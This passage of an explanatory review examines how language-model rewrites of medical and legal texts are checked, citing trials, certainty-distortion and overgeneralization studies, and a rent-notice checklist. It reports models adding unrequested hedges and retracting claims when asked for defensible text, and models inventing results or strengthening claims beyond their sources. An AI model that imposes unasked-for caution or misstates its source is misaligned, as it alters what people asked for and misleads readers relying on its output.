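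All three models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The scheme still works for any model, but only for trials. For scan reports, *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* used a simpler form. In that 2026 study, two radiology fellows each rated 500 summaries without knowing which model had written them. Separate items covered misleading information, missing information that a patient would need to act on, and helpful additions. It is sensible to rate helpful additions separately, because some automatic scores treat them as errors.

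### Whether simpler text has to be less accurate

Joseph and colleagues found a clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but the PLABA competition suggests that better systems can largely avoid it. Ondov and colleagues hired science writers to judge the entries on a three-point scale and converted the ratings to scores out of 100. The top system of 2023, based on a GPT-3.5 model, slightly outscored the human writers on completeness and faithfulness and came close to them on simplicity, with 91.5 against 93.6.

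In 2024 the judges assessed every sentence of 400 abstracts from 19 entries. The most accurate entry used BART, an older and smaller model, and scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity. An entry built on GPT-4o scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity, but it left out more of the source, scoring 81.2 for completeness against the BART entry's 94.7. Ondov and colleagues found no strong correlation between simplicity and accuracy when they compared scores abstract by abstract, so a sender doesn't have to accept false statements to get easy language.

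But the top system of 2023 also produced the largest fabrication that the organizers describe. Its prompt contained one sentence of an abstract at a time, along with the sentences it had already simplified. In one case it simplified the sentence it was given and then invented the rest of the abstract, including consistent but fictional results. The 2023 judges checked the accuracy of only three sentences from each of 40 abstracts, so their scores could easily have missed failures like this if they were rare. The organizers did not check all the output for fabrications either, so nobody knows how often they occurred.

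The people who judged simplicity were also professionals, so they had to guess what the public would find easy. Checking those guesses requires testing the texts with members of the public.

### What patients report about their own understanding

The largest benefit in any of these studies was for cancer patients who received simplified scan reports. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (Prucker et al., 2025) enrolled 200 adults having routine CT scans to track their cancer. Half received the standard report, written for the referring doctor, and half received a version simplified by Llama 3.3 70B and reviewed by a radiologist.

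The median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and the reading level fell from college to roughly ninth grade. Patients with the simplified report also found it less taxing and more useful. Their odds of reporting better comprehension were about 13 times as high (95% confidence interval 9 to 19), which doesn't mean that they understood 13 times as much.

Radiologists also looked for errors in the 100 simplified reports:

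| Problem | Reports affected | Severe | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Omission | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Inappropriate addition | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Between four and eight of the 100 reports had a severe problem, depending on how many had both a severe factual error and a severe omission. Because the sample is small, the true rate of severe factual errors could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Patients with cancer have many scans, which raises their chance of receiving an error. If 4% of reports contained a severe factual error and nobody reviewed them, a patient who received eight reports over two years would have about a 28% chance of getting at least one. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) relays the researchers' advice that patients should not simplify their reports with a chatbot unless a physician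 helps or reviews the result.

The trial provides good evidence that patients read faster and felt better informed, but weaker evidence that they understood their reports, because it measured comprehension by the patients' own ratings. Nobody asked patients whether their tumor had grown, and a patient whose report wrongly described a tumor as stable could still give it the highest rating for clarity. Patients also knew which kind of report they had, which may have influenced their ratings. Because the researchers assigned the two versions alternately instead of at random, staff could have predicted which version the next patient would get.

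Research on simplified scan reports relies heavily on ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (2026), a review of 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports, used ratings by patients, the public and clinicians as its main outcomes, along with readability formulas. Ratings would be a reasonable substitute for comprehension tests if people could tell how well they had understood a text.

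### When ratings and answers disagree

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested that shortcut in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 biomedical abstracts with summaries that people had written for the public, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract. One prompt gave no particular goal, four each aimed at one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and one aimed at all four qualities. The researchers recruited 150 people in the United States without medical training through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Participants read a summary without knowing who or what had written it, rated it, and answered three multiple-choice questions about the purpose, methods and results of the study it described.

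Readers rated the GPT-4 and human-written summaries similarly. The only significant difference was that readers thought the GPT-4 summaries aimed at informativeness gave less of the background they needed. But people who read the human summaries answered significantly more questions correctly. Readability formulas were misleading because they scored every GPT-4 version as easier than the human one. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries GPT-4 wrote to be simple.

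People who rated a summary higher, especially for faithfulness, tended to answer slightly more questions correctly. Ratings can therefore help identify a confusing summary, but here they did not show that one way of producing summaries was worse than another. People also misjudged their own knowledge. Among participants who called themselves experts on a topic, 21% answered more than two questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered it. Some of the self-described experts may have been rushing, since they tended to spend less time on the task.

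The main result is somewhat uncertain because the questions may have unfairly favored the human summaries. Another model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and the researchers reviewed them. All seven summaries of an abstract were tested with the same questions, but the paper doesn't specify whether Llama 3 wrote them from the abstract or from the human summary. If it used the human summary, that summary would have contained every answer, while GPT-4 might have left some out of its own summaries for good reasons.

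Guo and colleagues also had participants write down what they remembered, and found no significant difference. They scored these responses by counting how many words matched the summary the participant had just read, so a participant who remembered a false statement from the summary would have gained points for it.

### Asking readers about their discharge letters

Research on discharge letters has moved from readability toward safety. In an early study from New York University, Zaretsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite hospital discharge summaries for patients, then assessed the results with readability formulas and a standard scoring form for patient materials. According to *What's Going On With Me* (Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues, 2025), that study encountered significant problems with accuracy and completeness.

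Eisinger and colleagues wrote three realistic discharge letters in German, for high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. Each contained 24 pieces of information relevant to the patient's safety. Half were facts, such as the need to avoid painkillers like ibuprofen, and half were reasons, such as the damage those painkillers can do to the kidneys. GPT-4 then wrote five patient letters from each discharge letter.

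Two clinicians checked whether the patient letters covered each of 72 items fully, partly or not at all. They gave full marks to "Ibuprofen: You should avoid this painkiller" but half marks to "Avoid anti-inflammatory pain medications", since a patient may not know that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory. Eleven items were missing from most versions of the letter. Nine of these were reasons, mostly about preventing complications. The clinicians found medical errors less often than omissions, in 31 of 787 sentences (3.9%).

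Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, then tested one patient letter for each condition on 48 actors trained to play patients. Each actor read the standard letter and the patient letter for one condition, in random order, and answered open questions with the text still in front of them. Two clinicians marked the answers against the safety items without knowing which letter each answer came from. This design is close to ideal because the answer key came from the original letters and open questions make guessing harder.

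The table gives the share of safety items that readers reported fully. The "preventing complications" row follows from the study's other counts.

| Topic | Standard letter | Patient letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| Lifestyle and managing the disease | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| All topics | 38.5% | 45.7% |

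Readers also completely missed fewer items with the patient letter (24.3%) than with the standard letter (34.8%). Answers about medication improved most. The standard letter listed the drugs in a compressed table, while the patient letter explained what each was for. The gains were smallest where patients had to connect a symptom with an action or keep up a habit. At least half of the readers completely missed each of six items, five of which required understanding a reason or a connection, not just finding a fact. With either letter, readers rarely gave medically wrong answers, and their usual mistake was leaving something out.

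The overall gain somewhat overstates the benefit of GPT-4's letters. They omitted five of the 72 items, and Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the scores for both letters. Those items account for 79 of the 1,152 possible answers per letter type. If readers of the patient letter had missed all 79 and readers of the standard letter had reported them at their usual rate, the patient letter's share of fully reported items would drop to 42.5%, and its lead would shrink from seven points to four. Holderried and colleagues also analyzed all 72 items and report that the overall pattern stayed the same, so the benefit appears real. But a hospital should keep omitted items in its main score, since a patient who receives the letter will not know about them.

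Real patients would probably do worse with both letters than the actors did. The actors were not ill or worried about going home, and 63% of those whose education the researchers recorded had a university degree.

### Simulated patients

Recruiting readers for every new leaflet is slow, and having a language model play the patient is a possible alternative. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with real people. In the study, 99 members of the public each read three of four hospital discharge summaries and answered ten questions per summary, eight on content, such as the diagnosis and medications, and two on how clear the summary seemed. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions while playing patients of a specified age, gender, ethnicity, education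 level and experience of medical care.

The models reproduced people's common answers to factual questions fairly well, but their judgments of clarity less well. All four chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did, so a hospital that relied on them would overestimate how easily patients can find information in a text. On factual questions, every model's answers were also closer to those of people with a college degree than to those of people without one, which makes simulated patients least reliable for the people who most need a plain text.

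The largest mismatch between model and human answers came from a short summary full of technical language. One plausible explanation is that a model that can interpret the abbreviations has trouble answering like a reader who can't. Step-by-step reasoning improved some of the models' factual answers but didn't reproduce the full range of less common human responses.

The human participants also did not represent hospital patients well, since only one of the 99 was 65 or older. It is therefore still unknown how well a model can stand in for an elderly patient. A simulated patient is useful for catching an obviously confusing draft before real people see it. If it rates a text as clear, the hospital still has to check with real readers that they understand it.

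### Errors that each test misses

Experts can overlook gaps in a text because they already know the missing information. A doctor might approve "avoid anti-inflammatory pain medications" as faithful to the original advice without considering that a patient with ibuprofen at home may not know it is one of them. Asking readers whether they could take ibuprofen for a headache would quickly expose the problem.

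Questions written from the source have the opposite problem, because they don't cover what the model added. Nobody writing questions from the original apixaban instruction would think to ask about aspirin, which the invented simplification added. A patient could answer every question about apixaban correctly and still stop taking aspirin. An open request, such as "List every medicine you would stop taking, and for how long", would catch this error. So would an expert who highlights each addition, as the FactPICO graders did.

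Neither test shows what patients do at home. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025), where the CT trial took place, says future studies must determine whether simplified reports improve patients' health. For the harder parts of a discharge letter, Holderried and colleagues suggest adding pictures, short videos or teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words before they leave. Teach-back can also expose a faulty rewrite if the nurse checks the patient's answer against the doctor's original instructions, not the simplified letter.

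## Checking whether hedges and limits survive

A rewrite can keep the topic, names and numbers of its source and still mislead by dropping a hedge or a limit. Hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", limit how certain a claim is, so dropping one makes the claim stronger. Limits, such as "in adults over 65" or "for 26 weeks", restrict what the claim covers, so dropping one makes it broader.

### Measuring a change in certainty

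*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations for extra empty space behind the breastbone. A paraphrase by the model Qwen3 8B gave COPD as the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

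To measure such changes, suppose that every text $x$ expresses a degree of certainty $c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The certainty difference is the rewrite's certainty minus the source's:

$$\delta = c(\text{rewrite}) - c(\text{source})$$

$\delta$ is positive when "may be" becomes "is" and negative when "is" becomes "may be". Certainty distortion is the share of source–rewrite pairs in which $\delta$ is not zero, so it measures how often certainty changes, not by how much.

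Scoring the certainty of a single text is unreliable, so Belem and colleagues had an LLM judge compare the two texts directly. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. This one, GPT-5.4 mini, received the texts as Text A and Text B, with no indication of which was the source. It analyzed the signs of certainty in each, then picked one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle.

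Judges of this kind can favor a text because of its position, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order. If a judge preferred the same text both times but with different strength, they kept the milder answer. If it preferred different texts, they counted the pair as a tie.

They then checked the judge against 129 people, who compared 240 pairs in the same way. The people often disagreed: their agreement was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.47, while a typical participant's correlated with the average of the others at 0.34. The judge therefore predicts the general opinion about as well as any one person does, which isn't very good for deciding a single case. Its results are more useful for comparing models or prompts across hundreds of pairs. The exact percentages depend on how small a change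 it treats as "no clear difference".

Counting hedges is simpler, but it can mislead. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with summaries by a language model. Tentative words and words expressing certainty were both rarer in the summaries, so the loss of hedges did not show that the summaries sounded more certain overall. But the summaries did lose other clues to reliability. A second model mistook one of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when it read the full transcripts, and 32 when it read the summaries.

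### How often models change certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences reporting research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased both kinds of sentence, rewrote the research findings as if for *The New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives certainty distortion for each task.

| Model | Research: paraphrase | Research: news | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplification |
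|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 50.6% | 64.3% | 29.7% | 20.7% |

Simplifying for patients caused the least distortion on average, and four of the five models did better at it than at paraphrasing the same sentences. That is encouraging for hospitals, although about one sentence in five was still distorted. In one, "concerning for pneumonia" became "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they expressed uncertainty, so the rates may be lower for ordinary reports. The simplification figures are also less certain because people checked the judge only on paraphrases and news.

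News rewriting caused the most distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used phrases common in science journalism, such as "Scientists have", and stronger verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' "We find" and their verbs, and changed the stated certainty less often.

Journalists also change how certain findings sound. The same judge found distortion in 23.9% of journalists' sentences about these findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' sentences. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the journalists weren't all following the same instruction, may have known more than the one sentence the models were given, and had their own editorial aims. The researchers also kept only news sentences that closely matched the original finding, which probably removed some of the worst human distortions. The gap suggests that the models do more than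 reproduce the average habits of science news, but it doesn't show how a journalist would do on the same task.

Most of the models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Some imbalance would be expected if most sources were hedged, because a heavily hedged claim has more room to become firmer than weaker. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of hedged and firm sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the hedged research findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the firm ones. The general pattern had exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which weakened claims in X-ray reports more often than it strengthened them.

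Larger models did not solve the problem. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% with the smaller Gemini model to 69.5% with the larger one. GPT-5.4 changed certainty in 46.1% of cases, slightly more than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. It strengthened 15.1% of the claims, so it must have weakened 31.0%. A sender therefore needs to check for both strengthened and weakened claims. If "stop taking apixaban" becomes "you may want to stop taking apixaban", the patient may treat an order as optional.

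The researchers also tested whole documents, including summaries. Models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in research abstracts, but only 2% to 5% of the sentences in X-ray reports. Part of that difference may arise because many sentences in a full report contain no hedge to lose. These rates cover only claims that the judge could find in both texts, so they don't count warnings that a summary left out. No human study has validated the judge on whole documents.

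### When a finding about one group becomes a general rule

A summary can also broaden a claim without changing any hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three signs of this:

| Type of generalization | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A result about particular people becomes a statement about a whole category | A higher rate of blood clots with aspirin than with enoxaparin "among patients undergoing hip or knee arthroplasty for osteoarthritis" becomes "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" after these operations |
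| Present tense | A result observed in the past becomes a standing fact | Coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats becomes coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| Action-guiding | A description becomes a recommendation | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" become advice that it "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" |

They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, mostly of 200 abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals. Two specialists classified each text, and a third, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of the texts. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far higher than agreement on certainty, probably because tense and missing quantifiers are easier to identify than a slight difference in confidence.

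Taken together, the models' summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing a generalized conclusion as the abstracts themselves. Llama 3.3 70B's summaries had about 39 times the odds, while those from three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

A generalization is not always an error, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether each one was justified. Moving from "did not" to "does not" may be harmless, and patients need to know what a trial means for them now. The more worrying cases lose several limits at once. One trial concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide was superior to placebo in young people. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. Going through the conclusion item by item shows what disappeared:

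| Trial's conclusion | Summary |
|---|---|
| Youths with type 2 diabetes | Kept |
| Once a week, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg | Missing |
| Better than placebo at controlling blood sugar | "Effective", without the comparison |
| Through 26 weeks | Missing |
| With or without metformin or basal insulin | Missing |
| No effect on body mass index | Missing |
| No statement about safety in this sentence | "Safe" added |

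A sender can check any summary this way with little training. Not every missing item matters. A parent may not need the trial's dose range, but should know that the trial followed patients for only half a year.

#### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also used 100 full medical articles for which *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors, had published expert summaries. The expert summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion as the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

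If 20% of the human summaries contained a generalized conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, not 97%. The experts also wrote for other doctors, and press release writers might generalize more than these experts do.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify. The comparison with human summaries did not include Llama, so the article broadened the result. Peters told Live Science that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one notices the change in meaning.

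#### Evidence from newer systems

Peters and Chin-Yee suggested using Claude for scientific summaries, but that advice may not apply to newer models or other tasks. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. Another model searched the cited documents for evidence for and against each conclusion, and a judge decided whether the conclusion went further than the evidence.

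GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated about 25% to 27% of its conclusions, depending on the set of questions, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Combining conflicting sources is harder than rewriting one text, so these rates do not predict how often a model will overstate a single discharge letter, but they show that overstatement is still common in systems from 2026.

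### Possible causes

Belem and colleagues tested several explanations for the distortion, including chance. Models normally choose among likely words with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Randomness doesn't explain the problem, because distortion rose by 9% to 20% when the temperature was set to zero and the model took the most likely word each time. The rise was mostly due to models strengthening more claims.

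Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for overgeneralization. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The studies used different models and tasks and measured different changes, so both results may be right. Until someone tests both kinds of change together, a sender can't count on a low temperature to protect both hedges and limits.

The researchers also tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept, by asking them whether they supported each research finding. The answers had almost no relation to how the models later changed the finding's certainty (a correlation of about −0.1). Shortening a text may remove hedges, but differences in length did not fully explain the distortion.

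Other explanations remain untested. Models may have learned the conventions of each kind of writing, including the confident tone of science news. This would fit the high rates in news rewriting, but it can't explain why models also changed certainty when they were only paraphrasing. Training on human ratings could also contribute if raters preferred confident answers. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work that found this preference in question answering, but that work did not study rewriting.

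*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a possible reason for overgeneralization. Language models rated generic scientific claims more highly than laypeople did, so they may rate "the drug helps patients" as more credible than a cautious reader would. The study did not test whether models that rate generic claims more highly also write broader summaries.

Published research offers only indirect evidence about any wider effect. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in abstracts on machine learning and language technology fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" barely changed. Models that remove hedges could produce this pattern, but the counts don't show which authors used a model or whether their evidence justified more confidence.

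### Asking a model to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to keep. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for research findings, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to add unsupported content, and not to change how certain the text sounded. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

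The third instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. In paraphrases, the share of claims that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%. The share that became less certain, calculated by subtraction, fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

Balance across many rewrites does not make any one of them faithful. Suppose a hospital sends out 100 letters. In 20 of them a suspected illness sounds like a diagnosis ($\delta = 1$ on a simple scale), in 20 a firm instruction sounds optional ($\delta = -1$), and the other 60 are unchanged:

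$$\text{average } \delta = \frac{20 \times 1 + 20 \times (-1) + 60 \times 0}{100} = 0, \qquad \text{certainty distortion} = \frac{40}{100} = 40\%$$

Forty patients have a misleading letter, but the average does not show this because letters that are too confident and letters that are too cautious cancel out. A hospital should therefore track the total share of claims that changed, as well as the share that changed in each direction.

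A general request for accuracy is even less dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee tested a plain request for a summary, a request to work through the task step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts also contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
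|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across the models and settings tested, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). It helped only Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made models more likely to produce them, as telling people not to think of an elephant tends to make them think of one, but they did not test this. Belem and colleagues saw no similar increase in errors when they told models not to add unsupported content, so the effect may depend on the wording, the model or the type of error.

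Some newer models add too much caution when asked for accuracy. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predated ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%.

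The wording of the request made a large difference. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added unsupported qualifications beyond the level in the originals. When asked to make the text scientifically accurate, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as it did for peer review and retracted claims just as often.

Many of the model's changes corrected real overstatements. Two doctoral students compared a sample of claims from its most heavily qualified rewrites with the full papers. They agreed that the model had changed 48 claims, and both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. One unnecessary change cast doubt on a conclusion about simpler summaries, even though the paper's readability scores supported it. A careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the added qualifications.

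Even a warranted correction makes a translation or simplification depart from its source. The sender may want to know that a claim is overstated, but should hear this separately from the rewrite, so that a person can decide what to do about it. This study did not include patient instructions, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra would qualify a doctor's orders in the same way.

Checking the rewrite as a separate step may work better than adding another instruction to the prompt. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had yet answered. When asked directly whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Building the answer from the model's own judgment and separate checks of the cited papers raised that share to 95%.

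The model could therefore identify a limit that it usually left out. The same approach might work for a rewrite, with one request to produce the text and another to list every hedge and limit in the source and find its counterpart in the rewrite. Belem and colleagues also propose comparing each rewrite with its source, but they did not test this. Until someone does, a person should check the hedges and limits that affect what the reader will do.

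### Rewriting a rewrite

A hospital might summarize a doctor's note, simplify the summary and then translate the simplified version. If each step uses only the previous step's output, a hedge lost in the summary can't reappear in the translation.

Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times and compared each version with the original. For research findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. For X-ray reports, claims kept getting stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share of sentences that became less certain barely changed. X-ray reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the research findings, so they have more to lose, though the researchers did not establish that this was the cause.

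Repeated translation can also change the facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news story about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off, "writing off a passing car worth £50,000". The table shows how the story changed as Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated it into Thai and back.

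| Round trips | What the story reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | The driver was fined, and the car, worth "up to £50,000", was damaged |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation, and there was an explosion |
| 100 | A small car received the compensation |

The version after two round trips is the most relevant to a hospital because it still reads like a careful account of the same event, even though a destroyed car has become a damaged one and an exact value has become a maximum.

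Llama lost factual accuracy roughly four times as fast when translating news articles through Thai as through French. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts slowed the loss. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so current large models would probably do better.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text translated repeatedly into French and back soon settled, sometimes into alternating between two nearly identical versions. But a stable text isn't necessarily faithful to the original. If the first translation removes "may", every later version can agree without it.

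Stronger models still damaged documents in a test of longer editing jobs. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces the test, DELEGATE-52, which covers documents from 52 fields of work. Each task has a reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them. A perfect model would recover the original content, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for each task.

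After two edits, the three best of the 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) scored 94 to 97 out of 100. After 20 edits, they scored between 71.5 and 80.9, an average loss of about 25%. GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 after 100 edits and was still dropping.

About 80% of the total loss came from a few large drops of at least ten points in a single round trip, so a document that is still intact after several edits can lose a lot in the next one. Longer documents lost more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

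These tasks are more complicated than simplifying a letter, and the scores measure content rather than certainty. But both kinds of damage are easier to avoid if the hospital keeps the doctor's note and makes each new version from it. If a translator has to work from the simplified letter, someone should first compare it with the note, because the translator cannot tell from the letter alone that "you have pneumonia" was once "concerning for pneumonia".

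## Checking legal effect in translated and simplified texts

A legal notice gives its reader rights and duties, so leaving out one condition can deprive a tenant of a hearing even if every fact in the rewrite is correct. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) propose that a simplified legal text should convey the details and exceptions of its source and not misrepresent the law. Even swapping everyday synonyms can change the legal meaning. Most people use "automobile" and "vehicle" interchangeably, but under Quebec law "vehicle" also covers human-powered ones such as bicycles. A simplified insurance contract that replaced "automobile" with "vehicle" could seem to promise cover that the original does not give.

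The sender may be held responsible for such an error. Beauchemin and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That case involved a chatbot's answer to a question, but a passenger misled by a faulty plain-language version of the fare rules might make a similar claim.

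### A checklist for legal effect

This invented notice tells a tenant how to challenge a rent increase. The rewrite is also invented.

> Source: If you have no rent arrears, you may apply to the Rent Tribunal for a review of this increase within 14 days of service, unless you have accepted the increase in writing. "Service" means the third day after we post this notice.

> Rewrite: You have 14 days to appeal the rent increase.

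The rewrite contains no false statements and would be easy for a tenant to read, but checking it item by item shows how much of the notice's legal effect it has lost.

| What to check | Source | Rewrite | What the tenant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right or duty | The tenant | Kept | |
| Whether the act is required, allowed or forbidden | Allowed ("may") | Unclear | Think that an appeal is compulsory |
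| What the person has to do | Apply to the Rent Tribunal for a review | "Appeal", with no tribunal named | Complain to the landlord instead |
| Conditions | No rent arrears | Missing | Withhold rent in protest and lose the right to a review |
| Exceptions | Not if the tenant has accepted in writing | Missing | Sign the acceptance form, planning to appeal later |
| Length of the deadline | 14 days | Kept | |
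| What starts the deadline | Service | Missing | Count from the day the letter was opened |
| Defined terms | "Service" is the third day after posting | Missing | Have no way to work out the right date |

"You have 14 days to appeal" and "you have 14 days to leave" have the same grammar, but the first describes an option and the second is an order. Although most English readers would understand the difference, a translator working from the simplified version could write that the reader must appeal.

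The missing start date is the easiest omission to overlook because the number of days is still correct. Suppose the landlord posts the notice on 2 March and it is served on 5 March, so the tenant has until 19 March. A tenant who returns from a trip on 12 March, opens the letter and counts 14 days from that day will apply on 26 March, a week too late.

A plain version can keep all of this: "You can ask the Rent Tribunal to review this increase if you don't owe any rent and haven't accepted the increase in writing. Apply by 19 March if you want a review." It is shorter than the source and doesn't need the word "service", because the sender has worked out the date. A model given only the notice could not have worked out the date, because the notice doesn't say when it was posted.

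Notices that name several parties need an extra check that the rewrite has not swapped them. *TransLaw* (2025), a test of systems that translate Hong Kong court judgments, includes a prompt for a model to compare each translated sentence with its source. The prompt covers missing facts, dates and conditions, as well as added information and reversed roles, such as a plaintiff who has become the defendant. It doesn't cover whether "may" has become "must" or what starts a deadline, so a sender who used it for notices should add both checks.

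Models may be good at the first of these. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) tested models that convert laws into formal logic. The models correctly labeled every item they extracted as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. A sender could have a model label the source and the rewrite separately, then compare the labels. But even the best setup found only 84% of the legal terms it should have extracted, and comparing labels can't reveal a change in a duty the model never listed. The study also used laws, not simplified versions of them, so this use remains untested.

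### How often models lose exceptions

The most detailed count of errors in legal simplification is Le (2026), *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, which tested four models on 60 complicated articles from Vietnam's penal, civil and land laws. Each model explained every article twice, in simple terms and with a practical example, producing 120 explanations per model. Five law students looked for nine types of error. Two students checked each explanation independently, and the group then settled their disagreements.

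The table gives the number of errors for the main types, the total for all nine, and the students' average accuracy score.

| Error | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out an exception or limit | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Left out a core condition, person, right or duty | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Explained a legal term wrongly | 23 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
| Oversimplified | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
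| Invented information | 11 | 23 | 9 | 28 |
| Drew the wrong legal conclusion in an example | 29 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
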